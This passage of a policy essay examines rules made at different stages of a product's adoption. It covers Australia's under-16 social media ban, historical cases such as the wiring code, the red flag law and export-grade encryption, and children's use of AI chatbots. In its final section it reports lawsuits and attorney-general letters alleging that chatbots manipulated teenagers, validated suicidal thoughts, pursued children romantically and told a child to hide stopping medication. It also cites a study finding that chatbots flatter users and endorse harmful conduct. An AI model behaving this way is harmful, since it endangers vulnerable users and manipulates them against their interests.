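Stricter age checks on children also mean more intrusion for young adults. Suppose a face-scanning system estimates age correctly on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of two years. If a platform accepts everyone who looks 16 or older, someone who has just turned 15 has a 31% chance of passing, and someone who has just turned 18 has a 16% chance of failing. If the platform instead demanded further proof from everyone who looks under 18, only 7% of those 15-year-olds would pass on their face alone, but half of the 18-year-olds would have to prove their age in another way.

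To limit that intrusion, a company can require a face check only when an account's behaviour suggests that the user is underage. A child whom the software misses will then never have to prove their age.

### How many children lost their accounts

In January 2026 the Australian government announced that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Meta alone had removed 1,536,000 from Facebook and Instagram by November, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). That exceeds the number of young people the law was expected to affect across all platforms, which *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People* estimated at about 1,194,000. Many children have several accounts, and some open another after losing one. The number of removals is therefore a poor measure of how many children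 have left, so researchers have had to ask families.

The earliest surveys suggested that many children had stayed on social media. In late January, eSafety surveyed 898 parents for *Under the new age restrictions* and found that fewer children had accounts, but a substantial proportion had kept them. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, surveyed 12- to 15-year-olds who had accounts before the ban, and TechSpot reported that 61% could still use at least one.

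For a study published in the *BMJ* in late June, Barnes and colleagues recruited 436 teenagers aged 12 to 16 before the law took effect and questioned 408 of them again about three months afterwards. They reported that more than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. They seem to have counted teenagers who dropped out as non-users. Among those who stayed in the study, the share was above 90%.

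To isolate the law's effect, the researchers compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16. The two groups should be alike except that the law applies only to the younger one. They estimated a difference of 5 percentage points in daily social media use, with a 95% confidence interval from −92 to +83, which is compatible with almost any effect. The interval is so wide because only 49 teenagers below the age limit and 38 above it were close enough to 16 for this comparison. The older group was also an imperfect comparison, because someone who turned 16 shortly before the second survey was still under 16 in December and could have lost an account then.

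Simpler comparisons in the same study suggest a modest effect. Daily use of at least one restricted platform fell from 77% to 65% among 14- and 15-year-olds who used them, and from 89% to 85% among those aged 16 and over. The younger group's fall was 8 percentage points larger, but the groups were small and the older teenagers' use might have changed for other reasons. Two thirds of the sample lived in New South Wales, and the researchers recruited partly through advertisements on social media. Barnes and colleagues call the effects uncertain, and their study is too small to support the conclusion of Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association*, that "a simple ban is ineffective".

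The official evaluation is larger. It is often called the Stanford report because Stanford University's Social Media Lab is eSafety's main academic partner. Researchers surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 in November and December 2025 and again in March and April 2026. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%, while the share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) gives a much larger fall in its headline, but the number of accounts can fall faster than the number of children who have one.

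eSafety followed the same children from one survey to the next. Of those who originally had accounts, about 71% still had one at the second survey and about a quarter had none. Most of that quarter still used the platforms without an account of their own. Only about 6% of the original account holders had no account and had not used any of the ten platforms in the previous four weeks.

The survey also found that, among parents whose children had used social media in the past four weeks, the share who did not know about it rose from 23% to 33%. This is a reason to treat surveys of parents cautiously, since parents may mistake a hidden account for a closed one.

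This evaluation has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the law's effect from other changes during the same months. The children were several months older at the second survey, which would normally mean more social media use, so the law's effect may have been larger than the measured change. On the other hand, some children may have hidden their accounts from researchers as well as from their parents. eSafety also enforces the law it is evaluating, though outside academics reviewed the report.

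In the latest study, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in December 2026, researchers from James Cook and Deakin universities surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July (Xinhua, *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban*, 2026). Of these, 57 had lost an account and 60 had been asked to prove their age, but 105 had kept or created at least one account. At least 26 had therefore both lost an account and kept or created another, since 57 and 105 add up to 26 more than the number surveyed.

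Daily use was similar to that in a different group of teenagers surveyed in February 2024, almost two years before the ban, but habits could have changed in the meantime. The study included only 136 teenagers, so it could also easily have missed a modest fall in use. It is still useful because it took place seven months after the law began, when companies had had more time to comply, and found that most of the teenagers still had an account.

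### Why the effect was small

The most direct evidence is for weak enforcement. Among children in the official evaluation who still had an account, 50.2% said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* treats this as the evaluation's most important number, because these children had not needed to get around an age check. In March, when the government accused Facebook, TikTok and YouTube of not meeting their obligations, communications minister Anika Wells said, "Big tech is failing to obey the laws" (quoted in CP24's *Australia teen social media ban has little impact*, 2026).

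The government and eSafety have an interest in blaming companies rather than the law, but the 50.2% figure comes from children. In December eSafety was still investigating whether Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat were complying, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Under pressure from Australia*. Meta says it has improved its detection software and its barriers to opening a new account.

Britain introduced stricter checks in 2025 by requiring pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. Visits fell by 30% to 50%, as Barnes and colleagues note. Some of that fall was only apparent, because many people began using virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a visitor seem to be in another country.

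It is harder to tell whether children kept their accounts because evasion was easy or because enforcement was weak. In the evaluation, 37% of children who kept an account said it listed their age as 16 or above. Some will have entered a false birth date in response to the ban, but others had probably done so years earlier to get past the old minimum age of 13. A company that relies on the ages in its records will miss these children.

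Other forms of evasion were less common. About 12% of those who kept an account had used a trick such as make-up or another person's identity document, 11% had help from a parent, and 7% had used a VPN. These figures may be low because few children needed such methods. According to The Independent's *The huge number of under-16s still using social media in Australia* (2026), about 70% of children in the Molly Rose survey said the restrictions were easy to get round. These methods could therefore become more common if companies start checking ages properly.

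Network effects would explain why children want to stay on a platform. The experiment with American students suggested that being the only one to leave can be worse than staying, even for someone who would prefer that nobody used the platform. If a law removes one child in four from a group chat, the others still have most of their reasons to stay, and the removed child has a strong reason to return.

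The evaluation offers some indirect support for this. The share of children with an account fell by 30% on YouTube, where friends matter least, compared with 23% on TikTok, 19% on Snapchat and 11% on Instagram (not statistically significant). But YouTube is also easy to watch without an account, so children had less reason to keep theirs. Companies may also have differed in how they looked for under-age users.

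The pressure to join may be weakening. The share of children who agreed that most others their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%, and the share who thought children without it were missing out fell from 43% to 36%. Fewer parents felt pressure to match what other parents allowed. Use itself had barely changed, but if network effects are an important obstacle to reducing it, changes like these could lead to a larger fall later. Children were also sending messages more often (52% did so at least daily, compared with 41% before the ban), and friends who can reach each other elsewhere have less need of the restricted platforms.

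Better enforcement would help show which explanation matters most. Suppose Snapchat began checking every Australian account on a known date. If the number of accounts fell and stayed down, the lack of checks had been the main obstacle. If many children soon came back with borrowed or false accounts, regardless of where they lived or what their friends did, easy evasion would be the better explanation. If those who came back were mostly children whose classmates were still on Snapchat, that would point to network effects. Researchers would need to know which children were friends or shared a class, and the published surveys do not include that information.

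Following children who reach the age of first use after the ban would also help. A child who was seven in December 2025 probably had no followers to lose and no old account with a false birth date. If such children use the platforms at 12 as much as 12-year-olds did in 2025, existing habits and networks cannot be the main obstacle. If they use them much less while older teenagers carry on, the law came too late only for the older group. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the law may work best for children under eight. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that many adolescents see social media as critical to their social lives, which may make it harder to get existing users to stop.

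The official evaluation will follow its participants for two years, but the youngest were already ten at the start, an age by which most children have begun using these platforms. It can still track how many of the others open a first account. About one in ten children who had no account before the ban had one three months later, but without a figure for the same months of an earlier year, it is unclear whether that is fewer than usual. Later stages will add records from some children's phones and link survey answers to school tests and to medical and prescription records. These sources do not depend on what children choose to report.

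### How late the evidence of harm came

One of the strongest studies of social media and mental health examines Facebook's spread through American colleges, about twenty years before the Australian ban. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, then admitted other colleges in stages until it opened to the public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin combined the launch dates at 775 colleges with a health survey that students filled in between 2000 and 2008. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change at colleges that did not yet have it.

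Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges with and without Facebook. For example, if the share of students with symptoms of depression rose from 25% to 28% at a college with Facebook, and from 25% to 26% at one without it, they would attribute the extra two points to Facebook, assuming that the two colleges would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Using an index of many symptoms, they found that Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move a student in the middle of the range to about the 53rd percentile of poor mental health. They put this at roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job, and their evidence suggested that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

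The article came out 18 years after Facebook's launch, when the site had almost three billion monthly users. The students had answered the survey questions by 2008, so most of the delay came after the data existed. The study also did not settle the matter for teenagers in the 2020s, because it covers college students who used an early Facebook on computers, before smartphones and personalised video feeds.

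The comparison was possible only because Facebook had expanded in stages. Gans's models show why early use of a product can produce evidence, but if everyone gets it at once, researchers have no similar group without it for comparison. Australia's ban has the same problem because it started nationwide on one day. If the government had introduced it state by state over a year, researchers could have measured its effects more reliably, though some children would have waited longer for protection.

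Researchers still dispute the evidence on younger teenagers. Reviews generally find only small average associations between social media use and poor mental health. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist, argues in *The Kids Are All Right Online* (2026) that people have read too much into graphs showing social media use and mental illness rising together, because such graphs often cover a conveniently short period and cannot establish a cause. Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026), in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, reject a simple model based on screen time and give more weight to harmful content and the teenager's vulnerability.

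A small average can hide larger effects in some groups. Researchers on a decade-long Melbourne study describe the effects of social media as modest overall (1News, 2026). But among girls aged 12 and 13, using it for more than two hours a day was associated with about 11 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 girls. This does not establish that social media caused the symptoms, because unhappy girls may also spend more time online.

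*Some social media use can benefit teen mental health* (1News, 2026) reports on another study, of more than 100,000 Australian schoolchildren, in which moderate users had the best wellbeing and heavy users and non-users both did worse. The study compared individual children, so it cannot settle what would happen if a ban took a whole class off social media together. Children who stay off social media when all their friends are on it may be unhappy because they are left out, and a ban that worked for everyone would remove that disadvantage. Some non-users may also have had few friends to begin with.

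An Australian government study found that about 70% of 10- to 15-year-old users had seen harmful content and about 14% had experienced grooming behaviour, according to *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal. Such experiences are a reason to act even if social media's average effect on mood is small, though they might justify safer design rather than an age limit.

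### Speech and privacy

Critics argue that age limits infringe teenagers' rights to speak and to receive information. In late 2025 Reddit and, separately, two teenagers asked Australia's High Court to overturn the law, arguing that it restricts political communication. Supporters reply that under-16s can still read and watch a great deal without an account. This addresses the right to receive information better than the right to speak, since teenagers without an account cannot post or comment.

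Companies also warn that a ban could push teenagers to unregulated parts of the internet. The official evaluation found little sign of this after three months. Use of Pinterest rose from 17% to 22%, and that of BeReal, a photo-sharing app, from 0.2% to 2.2%, but only 0.2% of children had recently used the anonymous forum 4chan. But most children could still use the main platforms, so few had a reason to go elsewhere.

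The privacy objection to age checks applies to adults as well as children. According to The Star, eSafety replied that privacy and safety are compatible, and that Australia does not require companies to use any particular technology or to collect more personal information than necessary. The law also forbids companies from accepting only government identity documents as proof of age, and requires them to destroy information collected for age checks once they have used it.

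These rules reduce the risk, but companies and their contractors can still lose data before deleting it. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to challenge a decision about their age. Having the user's phone estimate age from a picture of their face, without sending the picture anywhere, would be safer but less certain. Inferring age from behaviour may require little new information, because companies already know a good deal about what their users do, but it gives them another reason to keep monitoring.

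### Other countries

Many governments decided to follow Australia before its results were known. By December 2026, Smalley reports, dozens of countries and the European Union had introduced limits or were working towards them. Indonesia and Brazil were among the first to pass laws of their own. The French National Assembly voted in January for a minimum age of 15. In June the British government announced an age limit of 16 and further restrictions on what platforms may offer. Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye had also moved towards legislation by then, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026).

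Geraghty and Goldstein count 12 US states with some form of restriction. Florida bars accounts for children under 14, Virginia limits under-16s to an hour a day, and other states, including Utah and Texas, have rules that cover everyone under 18. Federal courts have blocked most of these laws, wholly or partly, because they conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Florida's law is partly in effect.

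Researchers in Bradford, England, predicted in *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health* that policymakers would act before conclusive evidence existed, because causal effects are hard to study and the public supports stronger rules. In a British survey in 2024, 72% of adults favoured banning under-16s from having social media accounts. Waiting for Australia's later results would have given other governments better information about which age checks work, but more children would have opened their first accounts in the meantime.

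## Rules set early: electrical wiring, red flag laws and weak encryption

American car standards and Australia's age limit both came when most of the people concerned were already using the product. Such cases can show how well a late rule works, but not that an earlier one would have worked better. Nobody made the earlier rule, and anyone who imagines one now already knows which harm it should have prevented.

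The choice of cases adds to the problem. People write about leaded petrol and social media because those products spread widely and then caused trouble. There is less to write about when an early rule prevents harm, or when it ends a useful product before people come to rely on it. Suppose legislators made early rules for 20 new products, and 8 of the rules helped while 12 did damage. They left another 20 products alone, and 5 of those turned out to be harmful. A historian who studied only those 5 would conclude that early rules were badly needed, without ever seeing the 12 that did damage.

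Few comparative studies avoid this problem when choosing their cases. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy the way governments had handled them. The three cases below all involve rules that were set early, but they are also well known, so they cannot show how often early rules succeed.

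### How insurers and engineers agreed on a wiring code

In May 1881 Thomas Edison assured New York's fire insurers that his lighting system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". That year one insurer reported 23 fires in 65 New England textile mills. The New York insurers wrote five rules for installers, according to *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*. One was that wires should be able to carry 50% more current than their lamps needed.

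By 1895 the United States had five conflicting wiring codes. Insurers and electric light companies had worked out a joint code in 1890 and 1891, but the president of their joint body never reconvened it, and the insurers kept revising the rules alone. Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC History and Purpose* describes the national code of 1893 as entirely the insurers' project.

In March 1896 the light companies tried again and invited insurers, engineers, architects, fire officials and manufacturers to New York. The minutes of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules list 22 people. C. H. Wilmerding, who represented the power station companies, complained that they often had to throw out stock because the rules had changed. He wanted lasting rules but told the meeting, "We cannot make a rule today that will last for twenty years", so he proposed a standing committee that could change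 them. Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting* reports that the organisers sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment. Delegates from nine national associations recommended the resulting rules in 1897.

Most of the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* covers where installers should put wires and equipment and how to separate, join and protect them, but it also sets tests for some materials and fittings. Testers left rubber-covered wire, for example, in water for two weeks and in limewater for three days, then applied 550 volts for three minutes. The wire passed if its covering still had a resistance of at least a million ohms over a mile. Makers could use any rubber compound that passed, and the code lists about 30 brands from nearly 20 companies. Switches had to work with 50% more current and 25% more voltage than they were rated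 for.

The code also specified some design details, such as the minimum thickness of the rubber. It named seven acceptable materials for fireproof insulating parts, including glass, slate and porcelain, but a company with a new material could send it for testing before selling it. Local inspectors could waive certain requirements in writing where they were impracticable.

Nobody counted wired homes in 1897. About 8% of American homes had electricity in 1907, so at the growth rate given earlier for electricity, the share in 1897 would have been around 2%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* reports about 15,000 electricians in 1890 and 50,717 in 1900. It also reports that 78.7% of homes had electric light by 1940, so almost all of those homes were wired after the code existed.

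Wiring rules were easier to agree on than rules for most household hazards. A fire is hard to miss, and an investigator can often trace it to a particular wire. Insurers had a reason to demand safe wiring because they paid for the damage, and they could refuse to cover a building without it. Inspectors working for insurers or city governments could check the wiring before a builder closed the wall.

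Some cities made the rules law. Morris Mead of Pittsburgh told the conference that the rules should not rest on "Please, will you", and Massachusetts already required every city to appoint an inspector of wires. William Brophy, a Boston inspector, said that established firms gave little trouble but that cheap installers hid their work from the inspectors.

### Testing products before people bought them

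Product testing grew out of the Chicago world's fair of 1893. The fair had miles of untried wiring running beside jute and plaster, and in 1892 its insurers considered refusing to cover the event. The insurers called in William Merrill, a young electrical inspector whose employers in Boston had rejected his idea of testing equipment before it went on sale. In 1894, with money from insurers and some manufacturers, he opened a laboratory above a Chicago fire station. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose UL label is still on many American appliances.

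Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the organisation's authorised history, describes the first official report, dated 24 March 1894, on asbestos paper that a company was selling as fireproof insulation that would not absorb moisture. Merrill found that the paper was fireproof but not a reliable insulator. In 1895 he and his small staff ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. The laboratory began labelling approved products in 1906. By 1916 about half of the products submitted passed, and manufacturers paid for testing whatever the result.

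The same history acknowledges that the laboratory and other fire experts made a serious mistake in helping to popularise asbestos in houses and schools, since it later proved deadly to people who inhaled its fibres. The tests measured whether a material burned, so they could not detect a lung disease that takes decades to appear. Insurers who paid only for fires had no reason to look for one. The early rules helped to prevent fires, which were the known danger, but they also helped to entrench a material that caused lung disease.

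None of these accounts estimates how many fires the code prevented, and most come from the trade itself. The code's long survival is weak evidence that it worked, as the history of the American seat belt chime shows. Insurers helped pay for the laboratory in its early years, which suggests they expected testing to reduce their losses. From 1917 the laboratory was financially separate from the insurers' national board and charged manufacturers for testing. Insurers also founded IIHS to study car crashes, more than half a century after the laboratory opened, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes.

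### The man with the red flag

Britain restricted cars before anyone had built a practical one. The Locomotives Act of 1865, quoted in Snopes' *Walter Arnold, January 1896*, limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of at least three, one of whom walked 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Public Record Office Victoria, an Australian state archive, explains that the law dealt with steam traction engines, heavy machines used for farm and industrial work.

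Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* corrects the many accounts, including a law school blog post by Kyprianou, that say it lasted until 1896. After 1878, someone still had to walk at least 20 yards ahead to help with frightened horses, and the speed limits remained, according to the encyclopedia article *Locomotive Acts*. Counties could add their own rules and charge up to £10 a year for a licence. In November 1896, a new Act exempted vehicles under three tons from all these rules and let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour.

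Under the old law, a ten-mile drive took at least two and a half hours and required a crew of three. Kyprianou calls the 1865 Act a "crushing blow" to the early car industry, but *The growth of motor traffic*, from Traffic in Towns, says only that the Acts kept the car from taking root "for a few years" after the first one reached Britain in 1888. Imports and manufacture began in earnest in 1896, and Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles by 1914.

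The second view fits the dates better. The delay to cars was eight years at most, and for much of that time cars were rare everywhere. French and German makers gained a lead, but neither source estimates how much Britain lost. The loss may have been greater for steam-powered road vehicles, which were subject to these limits for three decades. That loss is also harder to estimate, because nobody knows what engineers would have built without the limits.

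Historians also disagree about why Parliament passed the Acts. *The growth of motor traffic* says the aim was to protect the railways from steam coaches. Kyprianou says the stagecoach and railway industries feared the car, but in 1865 the first petrol cars were twenty years away. Whatever the motive, traction engines could frighten horses and damage roads. The law went wrong by applying the same precautions to any vehicle with an engine. If it had required drivers to be able to stop within a certain distance, a light car with good brakes could legally have gone much faster.

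In 1906, Britain's Royal Commission on motor cars reasonably named dust as the main risk. Most roads had no sealed surface, and cars covered people, houses and crops with dust. Road builders solved the problem over the following decades by coating roads with tar, which also let cars go faster. A strict rule based on the best inquiry of the time would have dealt with dust but not exhaust gases. According to Chesterman, transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions.

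A majority of the commissioners also wanted to abolish the general speed limit, which was by then 20 miles an hour. Parliament did so in 1930, then introduced a limit of 30 in built-up areas in 1935, after road deaths had passed 7,000 a year. The new limit applied immediately to cars people already owned, so the early decisions on speed, at least, did not restrict later ones for long.

### Weak ciphers that outlived their rule

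To read an encrypted message, a computer needs the right key. The key is a number, and a longer one is harder to guess. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, while a 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many. In 1995 a French researcher found a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 computers.

For much of the 1990s, when the web was starting to spread into homes, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, because intelligence agencies wanted to be able to read foreign messages. Web software sold abroad could generally use only 40-bit keys to scramble data. It was limited to 512-bit keys for the separate step in which browser and website agree on a secret, which uses a different kind of mathematics. Software makers wanted every browser to work with every website, so the standard for encrypted web traffic included both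 strong options and weak "export-grade" ones.

The policy had drawbacks even then. According to Vermeer, it probably limited the global spread of strong encryption, but determined users could still get it. There is also some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals, and the policy slowed the use of encryption within the United States. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the limits.

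The weak options stayed in the software. Browsers and websites normally chose something stronger, so nobody noticed a problem, and removing old code risked cutting off an old device somewhere. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which worked like this:

1. A browser asks a website for a secure connection. An attacker on the same network changes the request so that it asks for export-grade encryption.
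2. A website that still supports this replies with a 512-bit key.
3. The browser never asked for a weak key and should refuse it, but a bug in several browsers, including Apple's Safari, let it through.
4. The attacker breaks the key and can then read or alter everything that passes, including passwords.

Breaking the key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many websites used the same weak key until someone restarted the server, so an attacker could break it in advance. More than a third of sites with valid certificates were vulnerable, including the public website of the National Security Agency, which had fought to keep strong encryption from spreading.

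Logjam, announced that May, exploited a different method of agreeing on a secret. In this method, the website's signature did not show whether the site had chosen the strong or the weak version, so the attack did not need a bug in the browser. Around 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable, and most of these relied on the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculation on that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

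Browser makers released updates that blocked the short keys soon after people learned of the problem, but it had taken 15 years to find. Neither attack led to known losses on any scale, and the attacker had to be able to intercept the connection. Vermeer adds that researchers found a related weakness in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard used by public safety organisations.

The problem with export-grade encryption was that it still worked long after people had forgotten about it. Internet engineers often have the opposite problem, when an option nobody uses has stopped working by the time they need it.

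### Why the wiring code aged better

| | Wiring code, 1897 | Red flag law, 1865 | Encryption limits, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in view | Fires, already common | Traction engines on roads full of horses | Loss of foreign intelligence |
| Main requirement | Install wiring as prescribed, with some materials having to pass tests | Drive slowly, with someone walking ahead | Keep keys short |
| Revision | Every two years or so | When Parliament found time | Export rules eased by 2000, but weak options left in software |

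All three rules were meant to prevent a specific harm. The people who wrote the wiring code had seen that harm in the products they were regulating. Parliament had seen it in traction engines, and the law then applied to cars as well. The encryption limits made the software's users less safe for the sake of intelligence gathering.

A test that sets a minimum lets products improve. The wiring code prescribed much of an installer's work, but its tests left wire makers free to exceed the minimum, as many later vehicle standards do for car makers. The limit on key length also specified a number rather than a design, but it was a maximum, and the keys it allowed offered less protection each year as computers got faster. In 1999, researchers needed several months and about 300 computers for the first public break of a 512-bit key of the kind used in FREAK.

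The people who wrote the wiring code expected it to go out of date. It had reached its 13th edition by 1920 and its 55th by 2020, according to NEMA's *The 1920 National Electrical Code* (2019). New editions came out about every two years at first and about every two and a half since. The text has grown from fewer than 60 small pages to nearly 900 large ones, so regular revision has not kept it simple. New editions apply mainly to new work, and some old houses still have wiring from the code's first decades. Under COPPA, another early rule, the FTC could update the list of personal information but not the age cutoff of 13, which shows the value of planning for revision.

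These features may have mattered less than the insurers, who had money at stake in every building they covered and could refuse to cover it. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of a well-written rule from the effect of someone with both a reason and the power to enforce it. The 1997 cookie standard also reflected an understanding of the risk and was later revised, but there was no way to make browser makers follow it.

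## AI chatbots, companions and toys in the home

American legislators have made rules for household AI products at different stages of adoption. New York enacted a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in November 2026, while the toys were still a novelty. The first state law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, when general chatbots had been on the market for three years and more than half of working-age adults were using generative AI. Many of the rules do not apply until 2027, so nobody can yet compare their results, but the laws already differ in ways that reflect how many people were using each product.

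### What children are using

Household AI comes in four main forms: general chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini; companion apps, such as Character.AI and Replika, in which the user talks to an invented character; toys with a chatbot inside; and voice assistants in smart speakers. The first two overlap. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out in its analysis *SB 1119* (2026) that many general chatbots also use emotional language and recall earlier chats, and that some users have formed romantic attachments to them.

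Survey estimates of how many teenagers use AI for company vary. Bernstein cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American children's charity, in which 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. The California analysis reports that about half of teenagers use companion chatbots, 24% at least weekly and 11% daily. When Pew asked about chatbots in general in autumn 2025, 64% of teenagers used them, but only 12% had sought emotional support or advice from one.

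The difference matters for Bernstein's argument that companions are not yet entrenched. If Pew's 12% is right, a rule on emotional uses would affect only a small minority of teenagers, close to the 10% Pew found for adults. If Common Sense Media's figures are right, half of teenagers already use companions habitually and would have reason to oppose such a rule. The definition of a companion probably explains much of the gap, since a teenager who asks ChatGPT about homework and then about a quarrel with a friend might or might not report using one.

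Younger children use chatbots much less. In another Pew survey in 2025, about 8% of parents with a child aged 12 or under said the child used one. Parents may not know about all of their children's use, as the Australian surveys found with social media.

### Default settings and parental controls

Companies can change their settings quickly, so the table gives a date for each one. Much of the information on companies comes from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The last row describes a sample of toys that a consumer group tested, according to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026).

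| Product | Minimum age and age check | Controls for parents | Response to self-harm or other danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13; software estimates which users are under 18 (January 2026) | Link to a teenager's account, switch off memory, set quiet hours (September 2025) | Can alert a linked parent to acute distress (September 2025) |
| Meta AI | 13 (2025) | Chat summaries, limits on characters and time (announced October 2025) | Sends teenagers to expert help (September 2025) |
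| Character.AI | 18 for open-ended chat, with age checks (November 2025) | Weekly activity reports (March 2025) | Shows crisis resources (2025) |
| AI toys in the test | Marketed for ages 3 to 12 (2026) | Few or none (2026) | Safeguards weakened in long conversations (2026) |

Chatbot memory and the use of conversations for training are usually on by default. As of 2025, ChatGPT remembered details from earlier chats unless the user switched this off, and OpenAI could use conversations from personal accounts to train its models unless the user opted out. Anthropic, which limits its chatbot Claude to adults, adopted a similar opt-out for training in August 2025. The experiments on defaults suggest that most people will never change either setting.

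The question of age is different for voice assistants, because a child can speak to a device in the kitchen without an account. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle claims that it had kept children's voice recordings in breach of COPPA. In March 2025 it withdrew a setting that let some owners stop their recordings from leaving the device.

Many protections for teenagers depend on a parent linking accounts, and few parents do. Snap's chief executive told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000, or 2%, of Snapchat's roughly 20 million American teenage users had an account linked to a parent's. The share may be higher for chatbots now, but for any teenager without a linked parent, the protections are whatever the company sets by default. Bernstein adds that a child can talk to a chatbot in complete privacy, whereas social media involves other people who may notice trouble.

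### Evidence of harm

The most serious evidence comes from lawsuits. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after months of talking to Character.AI chatbots. Her family alleges that the chatbots manipulated her emotions and encouraged her to isolate herself. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help.

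In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits, so no court decided in those cases whether a chatbot had caused a death. Lawsuits can reveal chat records and company documents that researchers would not otherwise see, but they cannot show how common such harm is or what would have happened to the same child without the chatbot.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about reports from parents. Parents described chatbots that posed as adults and pursued romantic relationships with children, and one that told a child to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication and how to hide that it had stopped. These reports establish that a problem exists in more than one product, but again not how often it occurs.

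OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 560,000 of its 800 million users. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These figures cover users of all ages and have no comparison group. Some users will have had these conditions before they used ChatGPT, and the figures do not show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse.

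Product tests show more directly what a chatbot can do. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and judged 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT responses to be harmful. The testers chose prompts likely to cause trouble, so an ordinary child would get such answers much less often. The same year, Ryan Brewster and colleagues tested 25 chatbots on simulated teenage health emergencies and found that companion bots responded appropriately far less often than general assistants. That comparison is useful because every chatbot got the same questions.

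Flattery is one way chatbots could harm ordinary users. In a study in *Science* that the California analysis cites, chatbots endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. After one conversation with a flattering chatbot, participants were less willing to repair a quarrel and more convinced that they were right. They also trusted such chatbots more and wanted to use them again, so a company that removes the flattery may lose users to one that keeps it. The participants were adults, and teenagers might react more or less strongly.

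### Evidence of benefit

Trials of chatbot tutoring have tested children directly, and the results depended on the chatbot's design. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students one of two versions of a chatbot for practising mathematics, or neither. The ordinary version raised scores on practice problems by 48%. The tutor version, which gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers, raised them by 127%. In a later exam without the chatbot, students who had used the ordinary version did 17% worse than those who had used neither, while students who had used the tutor version did about as well as those who had used neither. The tutor version therefore produced no lasting gain, at least over a few sessions.

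In a more encouraging World Bank trial in Nigeria, students who attended a six-week after-school programme with an AI chatbot scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than those who did not. They also had extra teaching time and guidance from teachers, so some of the gain may not have come from the AI.

The better trials of chatbots for emotional support have studied adults. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among participants diagnosed with it, considerably more than among people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations. In a four-week trial, researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 adults and found that those who chose to use ChatGPT most became lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have used it more.

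The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also quotes research in which users valued companions, often alongside human friends, for being always available and not judging them. There seems to be no long randomised trial of companion apps among children, and such a trial would be hard to justify ethically while the lawsuits continue. Legislators therefore have good evidence that design matters, some evidence that particular designs are dangerous, and almost no evidence on the average effect of a companion on a 14-year-old.

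### Rules for chatbots already in use

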